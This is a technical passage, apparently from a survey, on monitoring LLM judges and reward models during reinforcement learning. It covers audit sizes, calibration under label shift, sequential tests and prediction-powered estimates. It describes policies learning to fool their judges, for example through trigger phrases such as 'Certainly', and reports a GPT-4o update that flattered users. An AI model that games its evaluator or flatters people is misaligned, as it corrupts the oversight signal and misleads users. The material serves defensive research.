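Multiple-choice questions provide another way for difficulty to raise the false positive rate. Suppose a judge answers the question itself and approves only a matching answer. If it is right with probability $s$ and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options, it approves a wrong answer to a question with $k$ options with probability

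$$\text{FPR} = \frac{1-s}{k-1}.$$

When $s$ falls from 80% to 20%, the rate rises from 10% to 40% with three options, but only from 2% to 9% with ten. Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why judges did worse than chance on hard logic questions with three or four options. A judge that can't find the right answer to such a question rejects every correct output and still approves some wrong ones. The rate would be higher if the judge and the policy tended to choose the same wrong option.

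The strength of the answering model had a much clearer effect on whether judges caught errors. For each problem, Zhou and colleagues picked one wrong answer per model at random, and repeated the selection eight times. The two false positive rates reported earlier for Qwen2.5-72B, 32% and 83%, came from the same set of problems, so the gap between them is entirely within-group.

To see how the errors had changed, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic arithmetic mistakes and missing final answers. Stronger models' wrong answers contained fewer of these surface-level faults. Developers could make the same count at each checkpoint. If the faults become rarer in wrong answers within a difficulty group while that group's false positive rate rises, the errors have probably become subtler.

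A judge's own problem-solving ability also matters, but how much depends on the problem's difficulty. Across all problems, judges that solved more of them had higher balanced accuracy, and the relationship was close to linear. It was strongest on problems of medium difficulty, with correlations above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%. In one band of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they judged answers almost equally well.

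On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about ten points. Evidently, a model that can solve a problem may still miss a subtle mistake in someone else's solution. A judge's success rate on the training problems is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its error rates.

### Two judges frozen during training

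Agnihotri and Kapoor tracked judges while training a policy against them. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 5,584 competition-style mathematics problems in separate runs with different rewards. Two of the rewards came from judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. One, which they call a decision model, has an added output layer trained to return probabilities for a list of options, here "correct" and "incorrect". The other, the softmax judge, uses the original language model's probabilities for the letters labelling those options. Neither judge saw the reference answers.

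Agnihotri and Kapoor put the two options in both orders and averaged the results, to cancel any preference for the first option. They then adjusted each judge's probability $p$ with two constants:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right).$$

They fitted $a$ and $b$ once, on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and froze both judges for the rest of the experiment. In each run, the policy wrote 25,600 answers over 100 steps. They labelled every answer using the answer key but did not use these labels in the reward.

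| On the policy's own answers | Decision model | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average probability minus share correct | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

The bottom row covers all of training. Both judges were underconfident, and neither drifted towards overrating the policy. The policy's accuracy on a held-out test rose from 72.2% to 76.8% when the reward came from the decision model, 75.5% when it came from the softmax judge and 76.9% when it came from the answer key. The difference between the policies trained with the two judges is within the noise.

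They also grouped the results by difficulty, measured by how many of the policy's eight attempts at a problem were correct. At every level, the decision model ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than the softmax judge did. When only one of the eight attempts was correct, the decision model gave it the highest score 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the softmax judge.

Agnihotri and Kapoor take the steady difference between probability and accuracy as evidence that the policy did not exploit the reward. A steady false positive rate would be stronger evidence, because an average can stay level while wrong answers gain probability and correct answers lose it. They do not report the false positive rate for these runs.

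They do report the rate for a second experiment, on the 1,758 problems that the starting policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts. Over 50 steps, the share of wrong answers that the decision model judged correct stayed at 9–10%. Every problem was hard for the starting policy, so the mix of easier and harder problems could change less. The stable rate therefore suggests that the errors did not become much harder to see.

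Calibration was worse in this run. The decision model's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct, and its calibration error was 0.11. It also approved only 65% of the correct answers. The earlier formulas imply that about 40% of the answers it approved were wrong, despite the low false positive rate, because 83% of all the answers were wrong.

### How calibration can fail while the false positive rate holds

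The false positive rate describes only wrong outputs, so it can stay the same when wrong outputs become more common. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) defines label shift as a change in the proportions of the classes while the distribution of cases within each class stays the same. A classifier's predictions within each class therefore keep the same distribution too. But a stated probability that an output is correct also depends on the class proportions. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even an ideal classifier, perfectly calibrated on the old proportions, needs a correction for the new ones.

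Suppose a judge gives four fifths of correct outputs and a tenth of wrong ones an 89% probability of being correct, and gives all the others 18%. It approves any output it gives more than 50%.

| Out of 1,000 outputs | 500 correct | 200 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Given 89% | 400 correct, 50 wrong | 160 correct, 80 wrong |
| Actually correct among these | 89% | 67% |
| Given 18% | 100 correct, 450 wrong | 40 correct, 720 wrong |
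| Actually correct among these | 18% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.15 |

The judge treats each kind of output exactly as before, but both of its probabilities are now too high.

Something similar probably happened on the hard problems. The answers used to fit the two constants were 36% correct, compared with 17% in the hard run, and Agnihotri and Kapoor blame this mismatch for the overconfidence. Their other figures allow a rough check. The reward in that run was the judge's probability $p'$ plus partial credit for good early steps:

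$$p' + (1-p') \times 0.5 \times \text{progress},$$

where progress is the judge's estimate of the fraction of steps before the first error. Wrong answers earned 0.41 on average, and progress averaged 0.51 on failed attempts at these problems. The average probability for a wrong answer must then have been about 21%. To bring the overall average to 28%, correct answers must have averaged about 63%.

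If 36% of answers were correct, as in the fitting data, those two averages would give an overall average of $(0.36 \times 63\%) + (0.64 \times 21\%) = 36\%$, which matches the share correct. So the lower share of correct answers is enough to explain the excess, even if the judge didn't become worse at telling right from wrong. The check doesn't account for any correlation between probability and progress, and it covers only averages. But it fits the first experiment, where the policy was probably right much more than 36% of the time and the judge was underconfident.

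A rising calibration error therefore does not by itself show that a policy has learned to fool its judge. Developers should also check the false positive rate within difficulty groups, and can refit the judge's probabilities if only the proportions have changed.

Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, the company that built the decision model they tested. They ran each reward with one random seed, and only on mathematics. The policy was small, with 1.7 billion parameters against the judge's 27 billion. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a weak policy's errors are the easiest to catch, so the same judge might do worse with a stronger policy.

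### What comparisons between models say about training

Zhou and colleagues' comparison of finished models gives developers good reason to expect the false positive rate to change as a policy improves, but it does not show by how much. Separate models differ not only in strength but also in developer, training data and writing style. The 32% and 83% came from a Qwen judge marking a Llama model and a Qwen model, and Goel and colleagues found that judges tend to favour models that resemble them. Successive checkpoints of one policy usually have far more in common, which could make the change smaller. But a policy in training may also get thousands of chances to learn which wrong answers its judge accepts, which could make the change larger.

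Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used the same judges to measure how false positive rates differ between policies and how they change during training. Two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, were each trained on grade-school mathematics against four frozen judges. Before training, the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers a judge approves, was 6 to 11 percentage points higher for the larger policy. During training, the rate for a single policy rose by 31 to 60 points, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell. Comparing only the two starting policies would have badly underestimated the change during training.

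These rises contrast with the steady 9–10% in Agnihotri and Kapoor's hard run. Wang's four judges were much smaller, with at most about 7 billion parameters. Wang's runs also lasted longer and had no KL penalty, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a separate single-author study, reports that the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 65% to 89% on the same kind of problem, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. By the limit given earlier, the loss of easy errors could explain that rise only if at least 27% of the wrong answers had disappeared. When the reward came from the answer key instead, the judge's approval did not become inflated. Grouping problems by difficulty cannot replace this control, because ordinary improvement can also raise the share within a group.

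## Detecting a decline when correct labels are scarce

Developers can rarely get gold labels for more than a small fraction of a policy's outputs. A workable routine is to use most of these labels for a random audit at each checkpoint and some to check the outputs that the evaluator scored highest. Between audits, developers watch signals that need no gold labels. Only the random audit gives a dependable estimate of the evaluator's error rates, but the other checks and signals help developers notice trouble earlier.

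### How many labels an audit needs

For a random audit, developers sample outputs from the current checkpoint. They take only one per question because answers to the same question tend to share mistakes. A labeller who can't see the evaluator's verdicts marks each output correct or wrong. Developers then count how many of the wrong ones the evaluator approved.

Suppose the false positive rate was $p_0$ = 30% at the starting checkpoint, and developers want to notice if it reaches $p_1$ = 45%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the rise, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. With $\bar p$ for the average of the two rates, the number of wrong outputs they need from each checkpoint is

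$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2} = \frac{(1.34+0.57)^2}{0.15^2} \approx 163.$$

Developers don't know in advance which outputs are wrong, so they must label many correct ones to find them. If the policy is right 80% of the time, they must label about 815 outputs to find 163 wrong ones. If it is right 90% of the time, they need 1,630 labels, and at 95% they need 3,260. Labeling 815 outputs with the fifty-minute specialist reviews described earlier, at about \$17 each, would cost nearly \$14,000.

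A larger audit at the start allows later ones to be smaller, because developers reuse it in every comparison. Wrong outputs are also easier to find at the start. If the starting policy is right half the time, 1,000 labels yield about 500 wrong outputs. Each later checkpoint then needs only 94 wrong outputs, which takes 470 labels if 80% of its outputs are correct. As with the reward-model pairs, each new batch should include some of the original outputs for relabelling.

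### Extra checks of the highest-scoring outputs

Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, so mistakes among them are likely to spread. Developers can label more of these outputs than a random draw would include, provided they correct for the oversampling. If output $i$ had a probability $\pi_i$ of getting a label, it stands for $1/\pi_i$ outputs, and the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{FPR}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{wrong and approved}} 1/\pi_i}{\sum_{\text{wrong}} 1/\pi_i}.$$

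Suppose a checkpoint has produced 10,000 outputs. Developers label a random tenth of them, then another 100 from the 1,000 with the highest scores.

| Group | Labelled | Each stands for | Wrong | Wrong and approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 1,000 | 200 | 5 outputs | 40 | 40 |
| Other 9,000 | 900 | 10 outputs | 180 | 50 |

The weighted false positive rate is $(40 \times 5 + 50 \times 10)/(40 \times 5 + 180 \times 10)$, or 35%. Without the weights it would be 90 out of 220, or 41%, and the evaluator would look worse than it is. Every output needs some chance of being selected for labelling, because weighting cannot correct for a group with no labels.

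A rise in the share of high-scoring outputs that are wrong is also a useful warning by itself. Every labelled output counts towards this share, not just the wrong ones, so 82 labels per checkpoint are enough to detect a rise from 20% to 40% with the same power. But the share is not a false positive rate, and it can fall just because the policy has improved.

### Correcting for repeated looks

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If developers compare ten later checkpoints with the first, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 40%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives each of the ten tests a 0.5% false-alarm rate. The tests then require 276 wrong outputs per checkpoint instead of 163, which means labeling 1,380 outputs per checkpoint if 80% are correct.

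Testing after every new label is even worse. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a common way of monitoring a model judge, which tests the gap between the judge's scores and human labels over a moving window each time a label arrives. The test raised an alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing changed. In runs where the judge changed, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets, and developers can check it as often as they like. To apply it to the false positive rate, they start with a total of 1 and multiply it by 1.5 whenever the evaluator approves a wrong output and by 0.786 whenever it rejects one. If the rate is still 30%, the average multiplier is $0.3 \times 1.5 + 0.7 \times 0.786 = 1$, so the total does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often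 developers check it. If the true rate is 45%, the total reaches 20 after a little over 60 wrong outputs on average. If the true rate is only 40%, it takes about three times as many.

The total usually shrinks while the rate is unchanged, which delays the detection of a late decline. After 100 wrong outputs with the rate still at 30%, the total would typically be about 0.009. Developers can reset it to 1 at each checkpoint, but with ten checkpoints they would need to raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 200 to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. The method also treats the original 30% as known, so it needs a well-measured baseline or some allowance for error in that figure.

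*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a related method that raises an alarm when a lower bound on a model's running average loss exceeds the original loss by more than a chosen tolerance. But a running average responds slowly. If an evaluator's error rate is 10% at eight checkpoints and 30% at the next two, the average over all ten is only 14%.

An overall average can also hide a decline confined to one topic. Li simulated a mild drop in quality on a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even when a stronger judge scored 30% of the items, but one that tracked each topic separately did. Tracking topics separately requires a higher alarm threshold, because each topic adds another test.

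### Checking whether the evaluator itself has changed

Audit results can change because of the evaluator rather than the policy, for example when a company updates the model behind a judge without notice. To detect this, Li has the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labeled outputs at regular intervals. Neither the outputs nor the labels change, so a shift in the gap between the labels and the judge's scores must come from the judge. The method attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs where Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 110 of 120 runs where a stricter prompt changed the judge's scores.

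A fixed set is useful here because it stays the same. If the judge's results on it hold steady while its error rate in the random audits rises, the outputs have probably changed. The fixed set is still a poor measure of accuracy on current outputs, as the median programs showed.

### Signals that need no gold labels

Several quantities are cheap enough to track between audits. Each can miss a serious decline.

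| Signal | What it can detect | When it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators disagree more often | Errors that fool only some of them | The same outputs fool all of them |
| A longer inspection reverses more approvals | Errors that take time to find | The evaluator lacks the knowledge or evidence to find them |
| Scores from two separately trained reward models diverge | Exploitation of one model's own mistakes | Both learned the same bias from their data |
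| Evaluators' confidence falls | Confusing or unfamiliar outputs | Wrong outputs look convincing |
| Outputs become longer or less readable | Padding and tangled reasoning | Errors are short and tidy |
| KL divergence rises | Outputs unlike those on which developers tested the evaluator | A small change is enough to fool the evaluator |

Bai and colleagues' two reward models, trained on separate halves of one dataset, are an example of the third signal. The inspection test is the most expensive of the six but the easiest to interpret. Evaluators record a verdict at the usual time limit, then continue for much longer and record another. With a model judge, developers can compare a brief verdict with one given after extended reasoning. They can also track how much the judge writes, since Kenton and colleagues' judge wrote less as its verdicts got worse.

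KL divergence increases with harmless changes of style, and it can also stay low while the evaluator fails. Suppose 5% of the starting policy's outputs contain a trick that fools the evaluator. If training raises this to 95% and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is only 2.65 nats.

Agreement between evaluators is probably the most tempting signal, and it can improve while every evaluator gets worse. Suppose two evaluators make independent mistakes and have the same false positive rate, which rises from 30% to 90%:

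| Out of 100 wrong outputs | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 9 | 81 |
| Both reject | 49 | 1 |
| They disagree | 42 | 18 |

Agreement between the evaluators rises from 58% to 82%. If two evaluators each independently approve a share $f$ of wrong outputs, they disagree on $2f(1-f)$ of them, which is highest at $f$ = 50%. A rise in disagreement can therefore be an early sign of a decline, but disagreement can then fall as the decline continues. If the evaluators make the same mistakes, disagreement may never rise.

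Zhou found a similar failure in a panel of judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. During training, a Qwen judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while the policy's accuracy stayed near 20%. The share of wrong answers that all three judges approved rose from 44% to 55% in one run, and to an average of 65% over three runs. The wrong answers that the Qwen judge approved also became shorter, so a check for padding would have missed the problem. The models were small and answered grade-school mathematics questions without room to reason, which kept their accuracy low. When the policy could reason first, the gap between approval and accuracy was much smaller, about 9 to 13 points.

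In the same experiments, a judge told to recompute the answer while checking still approved 72% of the policy's wrong answers, but it approved only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. This suggests that developers could get a better signal by running both checks on a sample and tracking how often the second reverses an approval from the first. This works best for short-answer questions that the judge can solve.

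### Exact checks on part of the task

An exact check that covers only one kind of mistake can expose a failing evaluator. *PROBE* (2026) describes training a model to find rule violations by AI agents that use tools, with a model judge supplying part of the reward. One rule forbade changing a record without the user's confirmation. The judge reported 133 violations of this rule at an early checkpoint and 302 at a later one. A simple program that checked for unconfirmed changes found none at either checkpoint. The judge's count rose because the model was learning to produce conversations that the judge misread.

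A human check confirmed that the judge was unreliable. People found violations in 20% of 207 cases across four rules, and the judge found them in 77%. Here a rule-based program needed no human labels and could run on every output, but such a program can't replace the judge for violations that depend on meaning.

Developers can also use a model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses these rechecks to keep a running estimate of the checker's false negative rate, weighted towards recent results so that it stays current as the policy changes. Correcting the training reward with this estimate gave better results than rechecking alone in 22 of 24 comparisons. The estimate's accuracy depends on the rechecking model, and it doesn't measure false approvals because only rejected answers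 are rechecked.

### What one developer monitored

Published accounts of how developers monitor their evaluators are rare. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairly detailed one for a 106-billion-parameter model trained at Amazon. In the final stage of training, the developers tracked the reward, the average response length and the score on a separate set of prompts. New prompts can show whether a policy's gains carry over to other questions, but the same reward model supplied both the reward and the separate score, so a policy that exploits that model could raise both.

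A different model judge provided more independent evidence after training. The policy's win rate against a fixed reference model rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. This supports a real improvement, although the judges may have shared some preferences.

An earlier stage trained the model to search the web. Chang and colleagues removed a small bonus for giving an answer in the required format after the model learned to collect it by guessing without searching. Tool calls per question, including searches, fell and then rose. The longer searches appear to have been useful, because the share of attempts with more than 45 calls that earned a high reward rose from 24% to 43%. Someone monitoring length alone might have suspected padding. The reward came from the training judge, which sometimes gave different scores to the same answer, but later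 tests with a separate judge and a different search system also showed gains.

### Combining gold labels with model verdicts

Model verdicts can make a small random audit more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method that uses many model predictions and corrects their average error with a few gold labels. Let $f$ be 1 if a model judge approves an output and 0 if not, and let $z$ be 1 if the output is correct and 0 if not. With verdicts on $N$ unlabelled outputs, and both verdicts and gold labels on $n$ others, the estimated share of correct outputs is

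$$\hat c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - z_i).$$

The first term is the judge's approval rate. The second is the average amount by which the judge overrates the labelled outputs, and subtracting it removes the judge's bias. A 95% confidence interval extends

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-z}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

either side of the estimate, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the quantity in the subscript. When the judge is usually right, $f-z$ is usually zero and the interval is narrow.

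Suppose developers have gold labels for 400 outputs, of which 320 are correct. The judge wrongly approves 30 and wrongly rejects 10, so it overstates accuracy on this sample by 5 points. It approves 84% of another 10,000 outputs that have no labels. The estimated accuracy is therefore 84% minus 5 points, or 79%, give or take 3.1 points. Gold labels alone would give 80%, give or take 3.9 points. Matching the narrower interval without the judge would take about 620 gold labels.

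With a weak judge, this formula can give a wider interval than the gold labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge's verdicts an adjustable weight, which falls towards zero when they are uninformative. In the example, the best weight is about 0.72, and the interval from the 400 gold labels and the weighted verdicts is then as narrow as one from nearly 700 gold labels alone.

If developers use the evaluator they are auditing as the judge, the second term of the formula is the evaluator's approval gap. The basic method measures that gap only on the labelled outputs, so collecting more verdicts on unlabelled outputs doesn't make the estimate of the gap more precise. Developers can estimate the evaluator's false positive rate with a second, better judge. They use it to estimate the share of outputs that are wrong and the share that are wrong but approved by the evaluator, then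 divide the second share by the first.

The method makes no assumption about the judge's accuracy, but it needs correct gold labels. The labelled and unlabelled outputs must come from the same distribution. In practice, this means that they come from the same checkpoint and that developers choose at random which outputs to label. As with error rates, developers can't safely reuse a correction from an earlier checkpoint. The judge must also be independent of the labelled data, so developers who use the audit labels to improve the judge's prompt need fresh labels for the estimate.

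*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) combines this approach with the betting method, so developers can check the results at any time. In one illustration with very few labels, the combined method located a change that a test using only the labelled points missed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies the idea to lasting declines in a deployed model.

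### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

A judge saves the fewest gold labels when the policy is as good as the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it judges can at best halve the number of gold labels needed, however many verdicts it gives. They show that no unbiased method can make $n$ gold labels worth more than $n/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels.

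The correlation can't be high, as a short argument shows. Suppose a share $c$ of outputs are correct, and the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time but no more often than $c$. Calling every output correct gives an error rate of $1-c$. Following the judge, reversing its verdicts, or calling every output incorrect does no better. These four rules are the only ones that use the verdict alone, so the lowest possible error rate is $1-c$.

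Now sort the outputs by verdict. In a group where a share $p$ are correct, the gold labels have variance $p(1-p)$. This is at least half of whichever is smaller, $p$ or $1-p$, and that smaller share is the error of the best guess for the group. Averaged over both groups, the variance that the verdicts leave unexplained is therefore at least $(1-c)/2$. The total variance is $c(1-c)$, which gives

$$1-\rho^2 \geq \frac{(1-c)/2}{c(1-c)} = \frac{1}{2c}.$$

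Each gold label is then worth at most $2c$ labels, and never more than two. For a policy that is 80% correct, the limit is 1.6. The judge in the example slightly exceeded that, at 1.8, because it was right 90% of the time.

High agreement with the gold labels doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of gold labels needed. If 95% of outputs are correct, a judge that approves a random 95% of them agrees with the gold labels 90.5% of the time and has no approval gap. But its verdicts give no information about which outputs are wrong, so using it saves no gold labels. For the same reason, a fixed judge can become less helpful late in training. If the example judge kept its false positive and false negative rates while the policy improved from 80% to 95% correct, its maximum benefit would fall from 1.8 to 1.4.

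In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with yes-or-no verdicts, the possible benefit was often well below a factor of two, and it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using a judge's stated probabilities helped somewhat, but the factor-of-two limit still held when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

The proof assumes that developers choose the labelled outputs uniformly at random and that judging is about as hard as doing the task. A judge can save more labels where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised evaluator. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the policy, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Sampling separately within groups of questions may help a little, though in Dorner and colleagues' tests it rarely cut the number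 of labels needed by more than half. Li also cites a proof by Sfyraki and Wang (2026) that, with large samples, using the uncertainty of predictions to choose which outputs to label is no better than labelling at a fixed rate.

### How OpenAI weighed conflicting signals

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence available before the launch:

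| Signal | Result before launch |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| A test for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process |

OpenAI launched the update because of the positive response from users, and later said this was the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

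The favourable signals were less independent than they looked, because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward and the trial relied partly on the same kind of rating. If users tend to reward agreement, a more agreeable model will score well on both. OpenAI believes that the changes each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same period, attributes the problem to giving short-term feedback too much weight.

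More gold labels would have helped only if labellers had been asked a separate question about sycophancy, such as whether a response agreed with a user who was wrong. If they had been asked which response users would prefer, they might have repeated the trial's mistake. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

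OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy, give spot checks more weight and block launches over behavioural concerns even when user trials look good. Its account contains no figures, including how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. Without that record, nobody can tell how much weight a tester's unease deserves. Developers can build one by logging each tester's concern before launch, then running a small audit of the behaviour in question.

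## Deciding what to do about a measured decline

When an audit shows that an evaluator makes more mistakes than it used to, developers can continue the run, return to an earlier checkpoint or repair the evaluator. The choice depends on how much the mistakes weaken the training signal and on whether the policy can learn to cause them.

### How much error a training run can bear

If an approved output receives a reward of 1 and a rejected one receives 0, correct outputs receive $1-\text{FNR}$ on average and wrong ones receive FPR. The difference, or reward margin, is Youden's $J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$. With a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 10%, correct outputs average 0.90 and wrong ones 0.30, a margin of 0.60. If the rates rise to 48% and 15%, the averages are 0.85 and 0.48, and the margin falls to 0.37.

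Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what a smaller margin does to training under group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This algorithm samples several outputs for one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. If errors depend only on whether an output is correct, the share of correct outputs $c$ changes at the rate

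$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,c^2(1-c)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. When half the outputs are correct, $J/\sigma$ is 1.22 for the first pair of error rates and 0.78 for the second, so the policy improves 36% more slowly. The cost grows later in the run. Once few outputs are wrong, reaching a given level of accuracy takes almost twice as many steps with the second pair.

In this analysis, any positive margin eventually leads to full accuracy, provided the policy sometimes answers correctly at the start. The policy drifts when the margin is zero and gets worse when it is negative. Rad and colleagues saw the same reversal at zero when they added random errors to the rewards for Python programming tasks.

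Real training runs have limited time and often use a KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi note that with the penalty, training settles below full accuracy, at a point that depends on $J$. Random errors can then lower the final result as well as delay it.

Errors in judging outputs can still cause only a small loss in performance. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs on programming tasks with random errors added to the unit-test results. With a false positive rate of 30%, the best average test score was 0.905 when the false negative rate was 5% and 0.893 when it was 15%. With a false positive rate of 50% and a false negative rate of 15%, the best score was 0.886. Each setting had essentially one run, and taking the best score from about 26 evaluations can hide a late decline.

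Other policies tolerate less. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on a fixed share of questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, even though the margin was still 0.4.

### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

The margin is an average, so it can be positive even when one kind of wrong output earns more reward than a correct one. Suppose the evaluator approves every wrong output that opens with a certain phrase and rejects all other wrong outputs. If 30% of wrong outputs open with the phrase, the false positive rate is 30%. With a false negative rate of 10%, the margin is 0.60, as before. But a wrong output with the phrase always earns a reward of 1, while a correct output without it earns 0.90 on average. Training therefore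 makes the phrase more common. Once every wrong output has it, the false positive rate is 100% and the margin is −0.10.

In Rad and colleagues' analysis, a kind of output becomes more common as long as its average reward is above the average for that question. A phrase that gets approval half the time can spread while most outputs fail, but it becomes less common once many outputs are correct. Hard questions are riskier because correct outputs may be too rare to displace such a phrase.

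*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) tests such triggers on simple arithmetic tasks under controlled conditions. When the checker wrongly approved answers containing the word "python", the policy ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct reward. When the checker wrongly approved answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much extra reward a trigger earned and how often the starting policy already produced it.

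Faulty checks don't always lead to exploitation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that the share of wrongly approved programs did not grow during training with naturally weak unit tests that still had a positive margin. However, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and it was concentrated on tasks that an audit could identify in advance. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removes about half of the false approvals.

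Developers can look for a trigger by comparing the wrong outputs that judges approved in an audit with the wrong outputs they rejected. If a feature is common only among the approved ones, developers should also count it in outputs from earlier checkpoints. If it is becoming more common, they should act even if the overall margin is still comfortable.

### Why the most accurate judge may not train the best policy

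Plesner and colleagues compared model judges by training policies with them. The tasks came from HealthBench, which covers medicine, and PRBench, which covers law and finance. Each task has a list of weighted criteria, such as whether a response mentions a particular risk. The judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward combines those verdicts.

The researchers screened 52 models and chose 12 as training judges for Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured each judge's agreement with three reference judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and averaged the results. These are some of the figures for the harder HealthBench tasks, with approximate margins calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall:

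| Training judge | Agreement with reference judges | Margin per criterion | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

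Agreement with the references did not consistently identify the best judge for training. Qwen3 Next 80B agreed with them much less often than GPT oss 20B but trained an equally good 8B policy. Very weak judges could do harm. With LFM2 24B as the judge, the smallest policy's average response shrank from 808 tokens to about one. Policies trained with Qwen3 8B, a judge with moderate agreement, ended below their starting scores for reasons that remain unclear.

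One possible reason for the mismatch is that agreement counts every criterion equally, while the reward gives them different weights and GRPO uses only differences in reward between responses to the same task. A judge that is too strict on every response to a task can still rank those responses well.

Plesner and colleagues measured agreement on a fixed set of responses, so they don't know how accurate each judge was on the outputs of the policy it trained. The reference judges also scored the trained policies, so a preference they shared with a training judge could raise a policy's score without any real improvement. Plesner and colleagues ran no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so small differences between scores may be noise.

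These results are evidence against replacing a declining evaluator just because another judge scores a few points higher on a benchmark. A better test is to do short training runs with both judges from the same checkpoint, then compare the resulting policies using gold labels. Cost is rarely a reason to avoid trying several judges. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost an estimated \$0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, compared with \$133.20 for the most expensive reference judge.

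### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Returning to a saved checkpoint is the fastest response, and developers lose only the training done since that checkpoint. It makes sense when the share of correct outputs has peaked and begun to fall, as it did when Kenton and colleagues trained a policy against a judge without a critic. There is little direct evidence about resuming from an earlier checkpoint. Gupta and Joshi compare ten families of remedies for faulty rewards but don't include this one.

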